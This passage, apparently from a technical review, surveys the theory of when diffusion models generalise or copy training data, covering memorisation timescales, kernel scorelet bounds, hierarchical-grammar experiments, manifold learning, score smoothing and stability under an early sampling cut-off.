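One factor is above 2 and the other is below it, and both approach 2 as p/n grows. The choice of edge matters because a model starts to overfit when it learns the fastest of these modes, well before it learns the slowest. Including s² reduces both factors because it adds the same amount to the eigenvalue before and after doubling. If s² were as large as v², the slowest mode at p/n = 16 would take 2.3 times as long to learn after n doubled. At low noise, where the empirical and population scores differ most, s² shrinks in proportion to t, so neglecting it is reasonable unless n is close to p.

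Bonnaire and colleagues trained the model at t = 0.1 with p/n equal to 16, 8, 4 and 2, a range in which treating τ_mem as proportional to n is a poor approximation. When they rescaled training time by the full formula for τ_mem instead of by n, the training and test losses separated at the same rescaled time for all four ratios. This supports the full formula, which is a stronger result than showing again that τ_mem grows roughly linearly with n.

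The calculation also shows that, well after τ_gen and well before τ_mem, the gap between training and test loss is at most of order √(d/n). In the simulations, the squared error of the learned score during this period fell at about the same rate as n grew, so four times as much data roughly halved it. More data therefore improves the model produced by early stopping and gives the developer more time to stop.

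### Fewer features than examples

When n reaches p, the v² term in the formula vanishes, leaving s² as the lower edge. At low noise, s² is proportional to t, so the ratio of τ_mem to τ_gen then grows as 1/t and becomes very large. Bonnaire and colleagues do not settle what this means for the learned score. If n is larger than p, the model still overfits a little but can no longer represent the empirical score, however long it trains.

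George and colleagues had already located this boundary by calculating the training and test errors of the fully trained model. The test error is small when p is much smaller than n and rises steeply near p = n. When p is much larger than n, the training error is small and the test error is large. They also started 5,000 reverse runs from noisy versions of training examples, at t = 0.1, and counted how many returned to a training example. With 50 noise draws per example, many did when n was below p, and none did when n was above p. Starting each run close to a training example makes copying easier, so this result doesn't show that the model would reach training examples from pure noise.

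Most of this theory averages the loss exactly over the noise, as if the program drew noise infinitely many times for each example. George and colleagues also solved the case of a single fixed draw per example. At low noise, the test error was at least a hundred times smaller than with the exact average, and beyond p = n it fell as the network grew. This benign overfitting is possible because the network has to match only n noisy points. Small image networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, followed the same pattern. When they were large relative to the data, more draws per picture led to more copying.

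Ordinary training uses fresh noise at every step, so the number of draws keeps rising and the model moves towards the exact average. Long training therefore creates one of the conditions for copying. But copying starts later when n is larger for another reason, because in the full-batch experiments each face received one new draw per step regardless of the size of the training set.

### Scorelets

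The random-feature calculation depends on Gaussian data and one particular network. Favero and colleagues derive the linear law without either, using a local argument that applies to kernel methods. In these methods, a function K(x, y) determines how much a correction at point y also changes the model's output at point x. Kernel methods include random-feature models and, as Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler found in 2018, very wide networks with a suitable initialisation. The kernel of these networks stays fixed during training and is called the neural tangent kernel.

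Favero and colleagues assume that the kernel depends only on the distance r between x and y, and that for small r it behaves as

K ≈ K(0) − C r^ν,

where C is a positive constant. The exponent ν describes the shape of the kernel's peak. For data on a unit sphere, random-feature kernels have ν = 2 and a rounded peak. The tangent kernel of a network built from ReLU units, which replace negative inputs with zero, has ν = 1 and a pointed one.

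Now take a noise level σ much smaller than the distances between training points. Close to a training point yᵢ, all the other examples have negligible weight, so the empirical score is (yᵢ − x)/σ², a pull straight towards yᵢ. The population score hardly changes over so short a distance. The difference between the two scores is therefore mostly a small patch of inward pull around each training point, and a model has to learn these patches before it can match the empirical score. To find out how quickly it learns one, Favero and colleagues use a test function of the same shape, which they call a scorelet:

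φ(x) = u·(x − yᵢ) R(‖x − yᵢ‖/σ).

Here u is a unit vector and R is a smooth cut-off that is zero beyond a few σ. The scorelet is positive on one side of yᵢ, negative on the other and zero everywhere else.

A quantity called the Rayleigh quotient gives the average eigenvalue of the modes that make up the scorelet, weighted by how much each contributes. It is the kernel's response to the scorelet divided by the scorelet's squared size:

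- The squared size is of order σ²/n. The values of φ are of order σ, and the noised training set has only 1/n of its probability mass around yᵢ.
- The response is of order σ² · σ^ν/n². It involves pairs of points that both lie near yᵢ, which gives a factor of 1/n². The constant K(0) drops out because the positive and negative sides of the scorelet cancel. Only the kernel's variation across the patch remains, and that is of order σ^ν.

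Dividing the second by the first gives an average eigenvalue of order σ^ν/n, so learning the patch takes a time of at least order n/σ^ν. The factor of n appears because each example contributes only 1/n of the loss. The factor of 1/σ^ν appears because the kernel is almost the same at points this close together, which makes opposite outputs at them slow to learn. The eigenvalues of the modes that make up the population score converge to fixed values as n grows, so τ_gen does not increase with n.

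At a given n, halving σ doubles the bound for a ReLU tangent kernel and quadruples it for random features. A network should therefore take longest to match the empirical score at the lowest noise levels. Dodson and colleagues' image network almost never returned near-copies at very low noise, which is consistent with this.

### Testing the assumptions

The scorelet's average eigenvalue of σ^ν/n means that at least one of its modes has an eigenvalue that small or smaller. Other modes could have larger eigenvalues, and the model would learn those sooner, but the average still limits how fast it can learn the whole patch. Because e^(−λτ) is a convex function of λ, an error shaped like a single scorelet must keep at least a fraction e^(−Rτ) of its size along that scorelet, where R now stands for this average, the Rayleigh quotient. After a tenth of the time 1/R, more than 90% of that size remains.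 This does not prove when copying starts, because a real model has to learn n patches together, and corrections near one point can affect others.

Favero and colleagues therefore measured the time directly. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 8,192 ReLU units on Gaussian points in 64 dimensions, using one noise level per run. With an initialisation that keeps the kernel nearly fixed, the training and test losses separated at a time proportional to n and to 1/σ. The bound predicts this scaling for ν = 1, so it has the right form at least in this network.

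They repeated the experiment with an initialisation that lets the hidden layer change substantially during training. Such a network learns its own features, so the fixed-kernel theory no longer applies, but the results were consistent with the same two scalings. The linear law is therefore less likely to be an artefact of frozen features. For 128 training points, changing the batch size from 8 to the full set made no difference to the time in either version. However, a shallow network trained on Gaussian points is very different from a U-Net, and for large image models the evidence remains the measured law itself.

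The assumption that training points are well separated is mild for images at low noise, as Dodson and colleagues' bounds for CIFAR-10 showed. It fails for duplicates, because k copies of a picture put k/n of the mass in one place, which divides the bound for that picture by k. It can also fail when n becomes very large at a fixed noise level, because the points crowd together. In d dimensions, halving the typical spacing takes about 2^d times as much data, so crowding matters mainly for data with few effective dimensions.

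The two theories do not clearly agree about the effect of noise. In the random-feature calculation with p much larger than n, the ratio of τ_mem to τ_gen doesn't depend on the diffusion time, because the factor of Δ slows both stages equally. In the kernel argument, lower noise lengthens τ_mem specifically. Favero and colleagues present their argument as a generalisation of the random-feature result, and it does generalise the dependence on n. But Bonnaire and colleagues let the dimension grow along with the data, whereas the kernel argument keeps the training points fixed and makes σ small, so the two need not give the same dependence on noise. The ReLU experiment supports the kernel version for ReLU networks but doesn't settle the question for random features. Both theories also treat each noise level separately, while a real diffusion model shares its weights across all of them, so what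 it learns at one level may speed up or slow down learning at another.

The random-feature formula does not extend simply to a U-Net. The random-feature model has pd trainable weights and its training set contains nd numbers, so p/n is the number of weights per training value. For the 4-million-parameter U-Net in the CelebA experiments, that ratio falls from about 8 with 512 faces to about 1 with 4,096. Over this range, the times given by the formula are far from proportional to n, but the measured losses still separated at times roughly proportional to n. Either the parameter count is the wrong counterpart of p, or deep networks follow the linear law for reasons that the formula only partly explains.

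Using Gaussian data affects τ_gen more than τ_mem. The population score of a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction is proportional to its input, which makes it about the easiest function a network could learn. Photographs have fine detail that belongs to the true distribution, and a network may learn some of it through modes with eigenvalues as small as those of the scorelets. Favero and colleagues acknowledge that if the population score has components at arbitrarily small eigenvalues, their τ_gen is only the time needed to reach some fixed accuracy. Neither calculation therefore guarantees that a model learns what matters in real images before it starts to copy. In experiments by Wang, Finn and Liu, models trained on the parity patterns with no safe window started to copy before they had learned the pattern.

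### An earlier bound on fidelity

Two years before these papers, Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Properties of Diffusion Models*, had proved that stopping training early can bring a random-feature model close to the true distribution. (This is a different team from the Li and colleagues who proved the copying theorem.) They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. With n examples and p features, the part of their upper bound that changes during training is

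τ⁴/(pn) + τ³/p² + 1/τ,

up to constants. The last term falls as the model learns, and the first two rise as it fits the particular sample. With as many features as examples, the best balance comes at a stopping time of order n^(2/5), where the bound is of order n^(−2/5). For n = 100,000, that means τ of order 100 and a bound of order 0.01, before the constants. Halving the bound takes about 5.7 times as much data.

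The constants grow only slightly faster than the dimension d. This is encouraging because a sampler that follows the empirical score copies unless n is exponential in d. But the theorem requires bounded data and a population score that random features can represent with weights of moderate size. Nobody knows whether photographs meet the second condition with constants small enough to be useful.

The exponent 2/5 is compatible with the linear law. With eight times as much data, the theorem's stopping time becomes 2.3 times as long, while under the linear law copying starts eight times later. Both can hold because the theorem guarantees a certain accuracy at one moment, and a model may stay accurate long afterwards. The bound also contains no threshold for copying. Both of its rising terms have p in the denominator, and Li and colleagues conclude that more parameters help generalisation. George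 and colleagues found the opposite for fully trained models once p exceeded n. Early stopping may reconcile the two results, but a developer could not use this bound to predict when a very large network will begin to copy.

Li and colleagues tested the theorem on 1,000 numbers drawn from two Gaussian clusters 6 units apart. The model's divergence from the true distribution was lowest after about 800 passes through the data, then rose and began to oscillate. When they moved the clusters 30 units apart, stopping early still gave the best model, after only 100 passes, but that model matched the true distribution poorly. With further training it almost always produced just one of the two clusters.

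## What has the model learned when training stops?

Stopping before τ_mem keeps copies out of the samples, but the fidelity of those samples depends on what the network has learned by then. Marion and Wu call this the most pressing theoretical question about diffusion models. It is hard to answer with photographs because nobody can write down the rules a valid photograph obeys. With an artificial grammar, researchers know every rule and can check whether each sample follows them.

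### A grammar with several layers

The Random Hierarchy Model, which Cagnetta and colleagues introduced in 2024, builds strings in roughly the way a sentence divides into phrases and phrases into words. In the version used here, a program replaces one hidden symbol with a pair of symbols, then replaces each of those with a pair, and continues for L layers. The last layer is the visible string of 2^L symbols. Each layer has a vocabulary of v symbols, and each hidden symbol has m possible replacement pairs, all equally likely. The program draws these rules at random once and then keeps them fixed.

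No two hidden symbols share a pair, so anyone who knows the rules can check a string from the bottom up by replacing each pair with the symbol that produces it. A pair that no symbol produces is an error at that layer. With v = 16 and m = 4, 64 of the 256 possible pairs are legal. A string with L = 3 has eight visible symbols and seven pairs to check, so a random string passes with probability 1/4⁷, or one in 16,384, which leaves 262,144 valid strings.

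Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) worked out how much data a network needs to learn these rules in *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*. The m pairs that stand for one hidden symbol are interchangeable, so they tend to occur beside the same neighbours. A network can therefore group them by context, much as the older language-processing method word2vec groups words. The groups then serve as the symbols of the next layer up. The correlations that reveal a group get weaker with each layer, and the training set has to be large enough for them to stand out from chance fluctuations. Learning the rules at layer ℓ, counting from the visible end, therefore takes about v·m^(ℓ+1) strings.

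| Rules up to layer | Strings needed, v = 16, m = 4, L = 3 | Strings needed, v = 16, m = 3, L = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 144 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 432 |
| 3 | 4,096 | 1,296 |
| 4 | | 3,888 |
| 5 | | 11,664 |

These are estimates of scale rather than sharp thresholds. They grow much more slowly than the number of valid strings. The deeper grammar allows about 10¹⁶ strings of 32 symbols, but fewer than 12,000 examples should be enough to learn it.

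### Valid strings, new strings and copies

Favero and colleagues trained U-Nets with 400 to 700 million parameters on both grammars. The forward process replaced symbols with random ones. At each checkpoint they generated 1,024 strings, checked them against the rules and compared them with the training set.

In the grammar with three layers, models trained on fewer than 4,096 strings produced valid output only once they had begun to copy. Models trained on 4,096 or 16,384 strings had error rates below 15% after about 4,096 steps, before copying began, so with enough data there was a period when most samples were both valid and new. A model trained on 16,384 strings and stopped at 32,768 steps also used all the rules about equally often and combined them independently, as the true grammar does. This is stronger evidence of fidelity than validity alone, since a model could produce valid strings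 using only a few of the rules. However, the test was fairly easy because every rule was equally common. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues used rules of unequal frequency and found that models overuse common building blocks around the time copying begins.

The grammar with five layers shows what happens when there is too little training data. The model had 1,024 training strings, which by the estimate was enough for layers 1 and 2, slightly too few for layer 3 and far too few for layers 4 and 5. During training, errors fell in the lowest layers one after another, but errors in layers 4 and 5 became small only when the model started to copy. Before that, it generated strings in which short stretches were valid but did not fit together. No stopping time would have given strings that were both new and valid throughout, and more training would only have replaced invalid strings with copies of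 training strings. A developer who tracked only validity would have seen steady improvement and chosen the model that copied.

Favero and colleagues summarise these results in a phase diagram, with training-set size n on one axis and training time τ on the other. Copying begins along a line where τ is proportional to n. To learn the rules at a given layer, a model needs both a minimum n and a training time proportional to that minimum, and neither depends on how much data the developer happens to have beyond it. The diagram therefore has three regions:

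- **Partial generalisation.** Training has been too short, or the data are too few, for the upper layers. Samples are new but only locally correct.
- **Full generalisation.** The data are sufficient, the model has learned every layer, and copying has not begun. This region opens at about v·m^(L+1) strings and gets taller as n grows.
- **Memorisation.** Training has passed τ_mem, and samples increasingly repeat the training set.

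Experiments with the grammar also confirm that models trained on disjoint sets can produce similar outputs without having learned the data distribution correctly. Favero and colleagues repeated their earlier face experiment using two sets of 1,024 strings from the five-layer grammar. The two networks gave very similar outputs until they began copying their training data, although neither had learned the upper layers.

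Natural data have no such clean layers, and the network in these experiments had filters that matched the branching of the grammar, so the sharp thresholds may not carry over, but the general pattern seems to. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) predicts from theory that models trained on limited data produce samples that are coherent only over short distances, and that this distance grows with training time and the number of examples. It reports confirming this in diffusion models trained on ImageNet and on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

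### Means and covariances come first

For photographs, researchers can at least identify which statistics a network is using. The simplest are the mean of each pixel and the covariance of each pair of pixels. A Gaussian distribution fitted to a set of photographs has the same means and covariances but lacks the further structure that forms edges and objects.

In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) trained a U-Net on greyscale CIFAR-10 images and measured its loss on unseen photographs and on samples from such a Gaussian. The two losses were equal for about the first 1,000 steps, so the network was using only means and covariances to remove noise. After that, it began to do better on the photographs. The researchers saw the same sequence on CelebA. In the CelebA experiments of Bonnaire and colleagues, image quality settled only after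 about 100,000 steps. Unless the two set-ups differ enormously, a model stopped at τ_gen is well past this Gaussian phase.

Merger and Goldt (2025), in *Generalization Dynamics of Linear Diffusion Models*, had already solved the case of a network that can learn nothing else. Their denoiser is a linear function plus a constant at each noise level, and its samples are always Gaussian. Trained on the two points −1 and +1, it would learn the denoiser x/(1 + σ²), which served as the population answer in the two-point example. The speed at which it learns a direction in pixel space is proportional to

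aλ + (1 − a),

where λ is the variance of the training data in that direction and a = e^(−2t) is the share of the clean signal's variance that survives the noise. At low noise, with a = 0.99, a direction with λ = 1 learns at a relative speed of 1 and a direction with λ = 0 at 0.01, a hundred times more slowly.

Directions with λ = 0 appear whenever there are fewer training images than pixels. A set of 512 images with 1,024 pixels each leaves at least 512 directions in which the training images do not vary, although unseen images do. A fully trained linear model never generates variation in these directions. It overfits without copying, since its samples are random mixtures of training images. Early stopping reduces this overfitting because the network learns these directions last, and the best stopping time gets later as the number of training images, n, grows. Once there are more images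 than pixels, the divergence from the true distribution falls in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of pixels, provided that the data are Gaussian.

Bardone and colleagues also explain why structure beyond the covariance should take longer to learn. Their artificial data are standard Gaussian noise in d dimensions except along two directions. One direction has a larger variance, which shows up in the covariance. The other has a two-humped distribution with a variance of exactly 1, so it shows up only in fourth-order statistics (averages of products of four coordinates). They train a denoiser with a single neuron, using a new example at every step. The denoiser needs roughly d examples, up to logarithmic factors, to line up with the direction of larger variance, and at least d³ to line up with the two-humped one. For greyscale CIFAR-10 images, d is 1,024 and d³ is about a billion.

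Yet the U-Net moved beyond Gaussian statistics after only 1,000 steps or so. Bardone and colleagues attribute the difference to the two directions being isolated from each other in their model. When the hidden variables behind these directions are correlated, learning the covariance also moves the neuron towards the two-humped direction, and with a favourable initialisation it learns both from roughly d examples. Real images presumably have many such links, because the lighting that sets broad patterns of brightness also produces edges. This part of the argument is an interpretation, and a single neuron is much simpler than a U-Net.

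The isolated case resembles the parity patterns of Wang, Finn and Liu. Any smaller subset of a parity group looks completely random, so the network has no simpler statistic to learn first. This may be why larger groups took much longer to learn. In the Random Hierarchy Model, by contrast, every layer produces correlations that a network can use to learn the next layer.

Marion and Wu split their training and test losses by noise level and saw no meaningful pattern. They were checking whether the network learns to denoise at high noise before low noise, a plausible version of this ordering because high noise leaves only the broad outlines of an image. They hoped such an order would explain the rise and fall of FID during training. Their result does not contradict Bardone and colleagues, who found the Gaussian phase at a single fixed noise level as well.

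### The surface before the density

Most arrangements of pixels look like static. According to the manifold hypothesis, real images lie on or near a smooth surface, called a manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. A generative model then has to learn where the surface is and how the data are distributed along it. A model of faces that learned only where the surface is would generate convincing faces, but far too many of them might be smiling.

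Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *When Scores Learn Geometry*, show that the score contains much stronger information about the surface. (This is a third team led by a Li.) For a point x near the surface and small σ, the log-density of the noised population is

−dist(x)²/(2σ²) + log p(x̂) + terms for curvature and normalisation,

where dist(x) is the distance to the surface, x̂ is the nearest point on it and p is the density there. As σ shrinks, the part with the distance grows without limit, while the part with the density stays the same size.

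Take a circle of radius 1 in the plane, with data spread along it in proportion to e^(cos θ), densest at θ = 0. At σ = 0.01, the true score pulls a point 0.02 away from the circle back towards it with strength 0.02/σ² = 200. The pull along the circle, towards the dense side, is at most 1. An error of 5 in the learned score perpendicular to the circle shifts the resting point by only 5σ² = 0.0005. An error of 5 along the circle is at least five times as strong as the true pull and can send samples almost anywhere on the circle.

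A theorem by Li and colleagues generalises this. If the error grows more slowly than 1/σ² as σ goes to zero, samples end up on the surface. The error has to go to zero to guarantee the right density as well. If it only stays bounded, the model can produce any smooth distribution on the surface. In their experiment, a transformer trained on data from an ellipse produced samples whose density clearly differed from the true one, even though the problem was only two-dimensional and they had tuned the training.

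This makes it plausible that a network stopped early has learned the surface but not the density, although the theorem concerns tolerance to error rather than training time. It also does not rule out copying, because the training examples lie on the surface, and so does a distribution tightly concentrated around them.

Shen, Hsieh and He (2026), in *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models*, study copying through how finely a model's samples cover the surface. On a surface with k dimensions, n training points leave gaps of size about n^(−1/k). They prove that a model with a coarse score gives every patch of size n^(−β/(4k)) at least a fixed share of the probability it should have, where β is the number of times the surface can be differentiated. With k = 4, n = 10,000 and β = 8, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the gaps have size 0.1 and the patches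 0.01, so the model must put samples well inside the gaps. For β below 4, the guaranteed coverage is coarser than the coverage the training points already provide.

The proof follows the two stages of sampling. At moderate noise, the noised training set is very close to the noised population, so learning the empirical score there does no harm. At low noise, a coarse score mainly moves each point to the nearest place on the surface. Noise has by then carried points into the gaps between training examples, so they land on the surface between those examples.

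The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. At low noise, it allows only scores that point towards some smooth surface of known dimension through the training points. It shows that such a score need not be accurate, but not that gradient descent finds one. The paper's experiments give some evidence that it does. Early in training, the learned score lined up with the direction to the surface and the samples' distance from the surface dropped quickly, while few samples were copies.

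Early-stopped models may produce unrealistic samples, not just realistic ones in slightly wrong proportions. In the grammar example, the set of valid strings corresponds to the surface, and the model failed to learn that set when it had too little data. Learning the surface before the density depends on the surface being smooth, so that a network can pick it up from nearby examples. A generated hand with six fingers may look right in every small patch and still lie off the surface of real photographs.

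### Why a blurred score does not blur the samples

It is also unclear why a coarse score would help. An old way to get new samples from a training set is to pick an example and add noise to it, which amounts to sampling from a kernel density estimate. The resulting images are new, but they are just noisy copies of the training images. One might expect a network that learns a smoothed version of the empirical score to produce noisy copies too.

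Farghly, Potaptchik and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis*, explain why smoothing the score differs from adding noise to samples. Adding noise averages the density over nearby points, whereas smoothing the score with a fixed kernel averages the logarithm of the density. Where the density is practically zero, its logarithm is hugely negative, and any average that includes such values remains so. Smoothing the score therefore spreads probability along the data but hardly at all into the empty space around them.

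We can show this by placing the two training points on a horizontal line in the plane, at (−1, 0) and (+1, 0), and adding noise with σ = 0.1. The log-density of the noised data is the sum of a function of the horizontal position and −y²/(2σ²). Averaging the log-density over Gaussian shifts of width h replaces y² with y² + h², which only adds a constant and so doesn't affect the score. Samples therefore stay within about 0.1 of the line however large h is. The horizontal part does change, because averaging softens the steep step between the two points. The table compares noisy copies of the two points with the distribution that has the smoothed score.

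| Width h | Smoothed score: position along the line | Smoothed score: spread off the line | Noisy copies: spread off the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | close to −1 or +1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | close to −0.94 or +0.94 | 0.1 | 0.51 |
| 0.8 | 90% between −0.6 and +0.6 | 0.1 | 0.81 |
| 2 | close to 0 | 0.1 | 2.00 |

At h = 0.8 the samples fill much of the gap between the training points without leaving the line. At h = 2 they collapse onto the average of the two points, which is a new but useless sample.

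Farghly and colleagues prove the exact result for data on any flat subspace. On a curved surface it holds approximately, as long as the smoothing extends only a short distance from the surface relative to the surface's radius of curvature. For points on a circle, they found that more smoothing first improved the fit to the true distribution, then worsened it. For points on a wavy circle, light smoothing preserved the waves, heavier smoothing gave a plain circle, and still heavier smoothing put everything at the centre. So the surface the model fills in depends partly on the amount of smoothing, and the training points alone are not enough to determine whether the waves are real.

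The effect also appeared with images. The team took 100 handwritten 4s from MNIST, a standard collection of digits, and compressed each into 32 numbers. Smoothing the empirical score of these codes produced new codes that decoded to recognisable 4s with new shapes. Adding noise to the codes instead spoiled the digits long before they differed as much from the training images.

Farghly and colleagues smooth the score with a kernel, which ordinary training does not do, as a stand-in for whatever smoothness the network and the optimiser impose. Spectral bias makes this stand-in reasonable for a model stopped early. *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) offers some indirect support. It reports that in current image models, larger model error smooths what the network has learned and narrows the gap in denoising error between training and validation images.

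## What does ending the denoising process early do?

Farghly and colleagues prove that ending the denoising process early, at a positive cut-off ε, makes an exactly trained model depend less on each training example. Their result holds when the noise at the cut-off is large compared with the gaps between training examples. For images those gaps are very large, so the noise would have to be very large too. Stopping early also leaves this noise in every sample, and it is not obvious why that should help a model generalise. Adding noise to training examples gives noisy copies of them, while smoothing the score can give new samples.

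Developers adopted the cut-off to keep the training loss finite, not to prevent copying. For a noisy version of a training example, the target score is −z/√(1 − e^(−2t)), where z is the noise. With d pixels, its average squared length is about d/(2t) at small t. A network with bounded outputs cannot match this growth, so its total loss is infinite, because the integral of 1/t down to zero is infinite. Oko, Akiyama and Suzuki (2023), in *Diffusion Models are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators*, therefore average the loss only over diffusion times above a positive cut-off. Li, Chen and Li (2024), in *A Good Score Does not Lead to A Good Generative Model*, describe this as standard practice, with the sampler stopping at the same point.

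In the theory, ε is both the smallest diffusion time in the training loss and the time at which the sampler stops. Leaving out the times below ε doesn't change the exact minimiser at the remaining times, because the loss can be minimised separately at each noise level. A real network shares its weights across noise levels, so leaving out those times could affect what it learns at the others.

### How much one example matters

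A learning algorithm is called stable if replacing one training example and retraining hardly changes the result. A stable algorithm cannot be relying much on the peculiarities of any one example, and its training loss is a good guide to its loss on new data. Farghly and colleagues adapt algorithmic stability to diffusion models under the name score stability.

Train a model on the examples y₁, …, yₙ and call the learned score s. Then replace yᵢ with a new example y′ from the same distribution, train again and call the result sᵢ. The training algorithm is score stable with constant δ if

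E ‖s(y′_t, t) − sᵢ(y′_t, t)‖² ≤ δ².

Here y′_t is y′ with noise added, and the average is over data sets, replacements, noise and diffusion times from ε upwards. Only the second model trained on y′, so δ measures how much training on an example changes the score near it. If training is random, the definition pairs the two runs so that they differ as little as possible, for instance by giving them the same initial weights.

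At noise level σ, one extreme denoiser ignores its input and always returns the average of the training set. Replacing one of the n training examples, yᵢ, with y′ moves that average by (y′ − yᵢ)/n, so the scores before and after the replacement differ by ‖y′ − yᵢ‖/(nσ²), which shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The opposite extreme returns the nearest training example. Near y′, the model trained with y′ returns y′ and the model trained without it returns the closest example it has, at some distance r, so their scores differ by r/σ². More data reduces this difference only by reducing r. If the data vary in 30 independent directions, halving r takes about a billion times as many examples.

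Stability limits the gap between training loss and population loss. Write L_train(s) for the loss on the training examples and L_pop(s) for the expected loss on new ones. Farghly and colleagues prove that

|√E L_pop(s) − √E L_train(s)| ≤ δ.

For example, if the root of the training loss is 10 and δ is 0.5, the root of the population loss is at most 10.5. The proof uses the symmetry between yᵢ and y′. Testing the first model on y′, which it was not trained on, gives the population loss. Testing the second model on yᵢ, which it was not trained on, gives the same expected loss. Testing the first model on yᵢ gives the training loss. Both losses can therefore be measured on yᵢ, using two models that differ by at most δ in root mean square, so the triangle inequality gives the bound.

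A second version of the theorem compares the learned score with the two ideal ones:

E‖s − population score‖² ≤ E‖s − empirical score‖² + 2δ √E L_train(s) + δ².

A model that is stable and matches the empirical score closely must also be close to the population score. This is consistent with the exact minimiser copying training examples, because at low noise, with few examples, it behaves like the nearest-example denoiser and has a large δ.

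### Why a positive cut-off gives stability

Farghly and colleagues then bound δ for an algorithm that picks the function with the lowest training loss from some class. They assume that the data lie on a smooth surface whose dimension d*, the intrinsic dimension, is the number of independent ways an example can vary. Photographs of one object that differ only in the camera's angle around it have d* = 1, however many pixels they contain. They also assume that the data have a density of at least ρ > 0 everywhere on the surface, and that √ε is smaller than the surface's reach. The reach is the distance within which every point has a single nearest point on the surface. Any two functions in the class must differ by at most B/σ² at noise level σ.

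From here on, σ is the noise level at the cut-off, which is close to √(2ε) when ε is small. For any exponent c below 1 and large enough n, the result is

δ² ≲ C (CV/n² + G)^c, with C = max(B²/σ⁴, 1/(ρσ^d*)),

where ≲ hides numerical constants. V is the part of the population loss that no model can remove, because nobody can predict the noise perfectly from a noisy example. It is at most of order d*/ε. G is the mean squared distance between the learned score and the empirical score.

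The first half of the proof uses the fact that the loss is quadratic in the network's outputs, although it is a complicated function of the weights. If the function class contains every function, moving a root-mean-square distance h away from the minimiser raises the loss by exactly h², which makes the loss strongly convex in the outputs. Replacing one example changes only one of the n terms in the loss, so the new minimiser must be close to the old one on average over the noised training set.

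But an average over the whole training set can hide a large change near one example, and learning to copy one example is just such a change. The second half of the proof deals with this, using an inequality that Wang proved in 1997. It says that adding noise smooths out differences between starting points. Take any positive function f and average it over noisy versions of an example x, then over noisy versions of another example y. For any p > 1,

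mean of f around x ≤ (mean of f^p around y)^(1/p) × exp(‖x − y‖²/(2(p − 1)σ²)).

With p = 2, the exponential factor is about 1.6 for examples a distance σ apart and about 270,000 for examples 5σ apart. Let f be the squared difference between the two learned scores. If f is large near y′, it must also be large near every training example within about σ of y′. These examples make up at least a share ρσ^d* of the data, so the average of f over the whole training set is at least roughly that share times its value near y′. Dividing by the share gives the factor 1/(ρσ^d*) in C.

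In supervised learning, an algorithm that minimises the training loss exactly is usually stable only if the developer restricts the class of functions or adds a penalty. Here, the noise provides stability. The number of pixels does not appear in C, so Farghly and colleagues infer that diffusion models adapt automatically to the intrinsic dimension of their data.

The theorem covers the empirical score, for which G = 0 and B can be the diameter of the data. If a class of functions is too small to match the empirical score, G stays above zero and the bound does not vanish, however large n becomes. The guarantee is therefore strongest for the empirical score, which copies the training data at low noise. It is of little use for a network whose developer stopped training early, because such a network is far from the empirical score and does not minimise the loss.

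### How large the constants are

For d* above 4 and small ε, Farghly and colleagues simplify C to order ε^(−d*/2)/ρ. Suppose d* = 30, ε = 0.01 and n = 50,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. Then ε^(−d*/2) is 10³⁰, while 1/n² is 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. Keeping the factor of 2 in σ² ≈ 2ε reduces C to about 3 × 10²⁵, which makes no practical difference.

The next table gives the size of the bound for other intrinsic dimensions, with B = ρ = 1, c close to 1 and V = d*/(2ε). Numerical constants are dropped, so δ is about C√V/n. The proof also requires n to be at least 4/(ρσ^d*), shown in the third column, so that a typical training example has others within a distance σ of it.

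| d* | C | Smallest n for the proof | δ at n = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 200 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 125,000 | 500,000 | 43 |
| 8 | 6 million | 25 million | 2,500 |
| 30 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²² |

The assumption that two functions differ by at most B/σ² already implies δ ≤ 50 without the theorem. The theorem gives a much tighter bound in two or four dimensions, but from six dimensions upwards, 50,000 examples are too few for its proof to apply. For images, the theorem shows only that δ eventually falls almost in proportion to 1/n at a fixed cut-off. If d* is anywhere near 30, nobody will ever have enough images to reach that stage.

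A better proof might improve these constants, which are very loose, as is common in learning theory. The requirement on n would be harder to remove, because the argument relies on comparing an example with neighbours that become indistinguishable from it once noise is added. At ε = 0.01, a set of 50,000 images has practically no such neighbours, apart from near-duplicates.

### Training points plus noise

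Farghly and colleagues also tested the cut-off, ε, in a small experiment. They drew 40 numbers from a one-dimensional Gaussian and ran a sampler with the empirical score of those numbers, varying ε from 0.00001 to 1. As ε increased, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution fell and then rose. They conclude that ending early is an effective form of regularisation.

Statisticians know this curve from kernel density estimates. Apart from a very slight shrinkage, a perfect sampler that follows the empirical score down to ε draws from such an estimate, and the noise level is what statisticians call the bandwidth. For n points from a standard normal distribution, the expected squared error of this estimate, as a fraction of the true density's own squared size, is

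1 + 1/(nσ) + (1 − 1/n)/√(1 + σ²) − 2√2/√(2 + σ²).

| Noise σ added to 40 training points | Relative squared error |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.29 |

With too little noise, the estimate is a series of spikes, and with too much, it is flatter than the true density. In every row, including the best one, the sampler picks one of the same 40 numbers and adds noise to it. The lower error means the estimate is closer to the true density, but it doesn't measure whether the model has learned to produce anything other than noisy copies of those numbers.

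Li, Chen and Li make this objection in general form. They prove that, with enough data, the empirical score comes arbitrarily close to the population score at diffusion times above ε. Existing theorems then guarantee that the samples nearly follow the true distribution with slight noise added. They also prove the copying theorem, restated by Wu and colleagues, that the same samples nearly follow the blurred training set. A model can therefore pass the usual theoretical test of success while every sample is a training example plus noise. The CIFAR-10 images they generated with the exact empirical score were just blurred training images. In two dimensions with ε = 0.01, samples from the empirical score clustered around the training points, while samples from the population score spread out like new draws from the true distribution.

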